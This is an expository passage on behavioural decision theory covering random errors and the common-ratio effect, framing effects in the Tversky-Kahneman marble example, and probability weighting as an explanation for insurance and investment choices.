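Some of the choices that appear to violate expected utility may be errors. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* discusses a suggestion by the economist Graham Loomes that random errors can increase the effect in some cases. In the second pair, the chances of winning are divided by four, so the difference in expected utility between the options is also divided by four, and people are more likely to choose the wrong one.

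Suppose someone maximises expected utility and prefers £30 for certain to an 80% chance of £50, but picks the wrong option 10% of the time. If both chances are divided by four, to 25% and 20%, they pick the wrong option about 37% of the time under a standard model of random error. Across the two choices, they have a 33% chance of picking the £30 option first and the £50 option second, but only a 6% chance of the reverse. An experimenter who counts these patterns in a group of such people will find a common ratio effect, although everyone has expected utility preferences. But most of them would still choose the £30 option both times, so random errors of this kind can't explain why a majority would switch in a uniform group.

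Besides probability weighting and errors, the other available option can also affect a choice. In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) gave subjects choices like those of Allais and varied how the payoffs of the two lotteries coincided. They found that both probability weighting and the other option affected choices. A rule such as Buchak's scores each lottery separately, so it can account for the weighting but, unlike regret theory, not for the effect of the other option.

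Some choices are hard to describe as anything but mistakes. Starmer reports an example by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which 88 subjects chose between two boxes of coloured marbles. For every colour, the second box paid at least as much as the first, and for some colours it paid more. All 88 subjects chose the second box. Tversky and Kahneman then described the same two lotteries differently, by combining marbles that paid the same amount:

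- *Better lottery*: 7% chance of winning $45, 1% chance of losing $10, 2% chance of losing $15, otherwise nothing
- *Worse lottery*: 6% chance of winning $45, 1% chance of winning $30, 3% chance of losing $15, otherwise nothing

This time, 58% chose the worse lottery. No ranking of lotteries explains both results. Everyone avoided the worse lottery when they could easily see it was worse, so it seems fair to call the 58% mistaken.

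The same reasoning is harder to apply to Allais's problems, because Savage came to regard his own answers as a mistake but Allais did not. In their urn experiment, Dominiak and colleagues found that subjects who violated following through or separability were less confident in their answers. They may have suspected a mistake, but people also feel unsure when two options seem almost equally good.

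Clearer descriptions or more time may remove a departure from expected utility that is a mistake, but should not remove one that reflects a settled preference. The difference matters for predictions because someone whose violations are all random errors will behave, on average, much more like an expected utility maximiser than a resolute follower of Buchak's rule will.

### Insurance and investment

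According to Starmer, several experiments found that violations of expected utility were concentrated in choices where some outcome was almost certain or almost impossible. Such choices are common outside the laboratory. Insurance, for example, usually covers unlikely losses, and people's insurance choices can help show whether they are cautious because extra money is worth less to them the more they have or because they weight probabilities.

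Suppose someone has a 5% chance of losing $500, which is an average loss of $25. If their utility is proportional to money and r(p) = p², they would pay up to $48.75 for full insurance. An expected utility maximiser with a concave enough utility function would pay the same, so we can't tell from this premium alone which rule the person follows.

A smaller loss can distinguish probability weighting from expected utility maximisation. The person who weights probabilities would pay up to $4.88 to insure against a 5% chance of losing $50, which is almost twice the average loss, as in the $500 case. An expected utility maximiser with an exponential utility function fitted to the $500 case would pay only about $2.66, because a smooth utility function is almost straight over small amounts of money. Uzi Segal and Avia Spivak showed in 1990 that many implausible predictions about insurance come from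 this property, and that probability weighting avoids them while other smooth alternatives to expected utility do not.

Peter Wakker, Richard Thaler and Amos Tversky studied an insurance policy that has a small chance of not paying a valid claim. If that chance is 1%, an expected utility maximiser should want a discount of only about 1%, but people in surveys wanted a much larger one. The rule r(p) = p² does not explain this, because it also implies a discount of about 1% in the $500 example. To explain it, the weighting function has to fall much more steeply just below certainty. Many laboratory studies have found weighting functions of roughly that shape, which also give extra weight to small chances of winning. However, the survey answers are hypothetical, and people may also dislike the policy because they expect a dispute with the insurer.

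Investment provides evidence about how far ahead people plan. Shares have historically earned much more than bonds, and ordinary expected utility models can explain the difference only if investors are implausibly cautious. Shlomo Benartzi and Thaler showed that the difference fits prospect theory if investors feel losses about twice as strongly as gains and evaluate their investments once a year. Like Samuelson's colleague refusing a single bet, such investors pass up gains that they might take if they considered many years together. Starmer finds this explanation convincing, but Benartzi and Thaler inferred it from market returns without observing investors making their plans.
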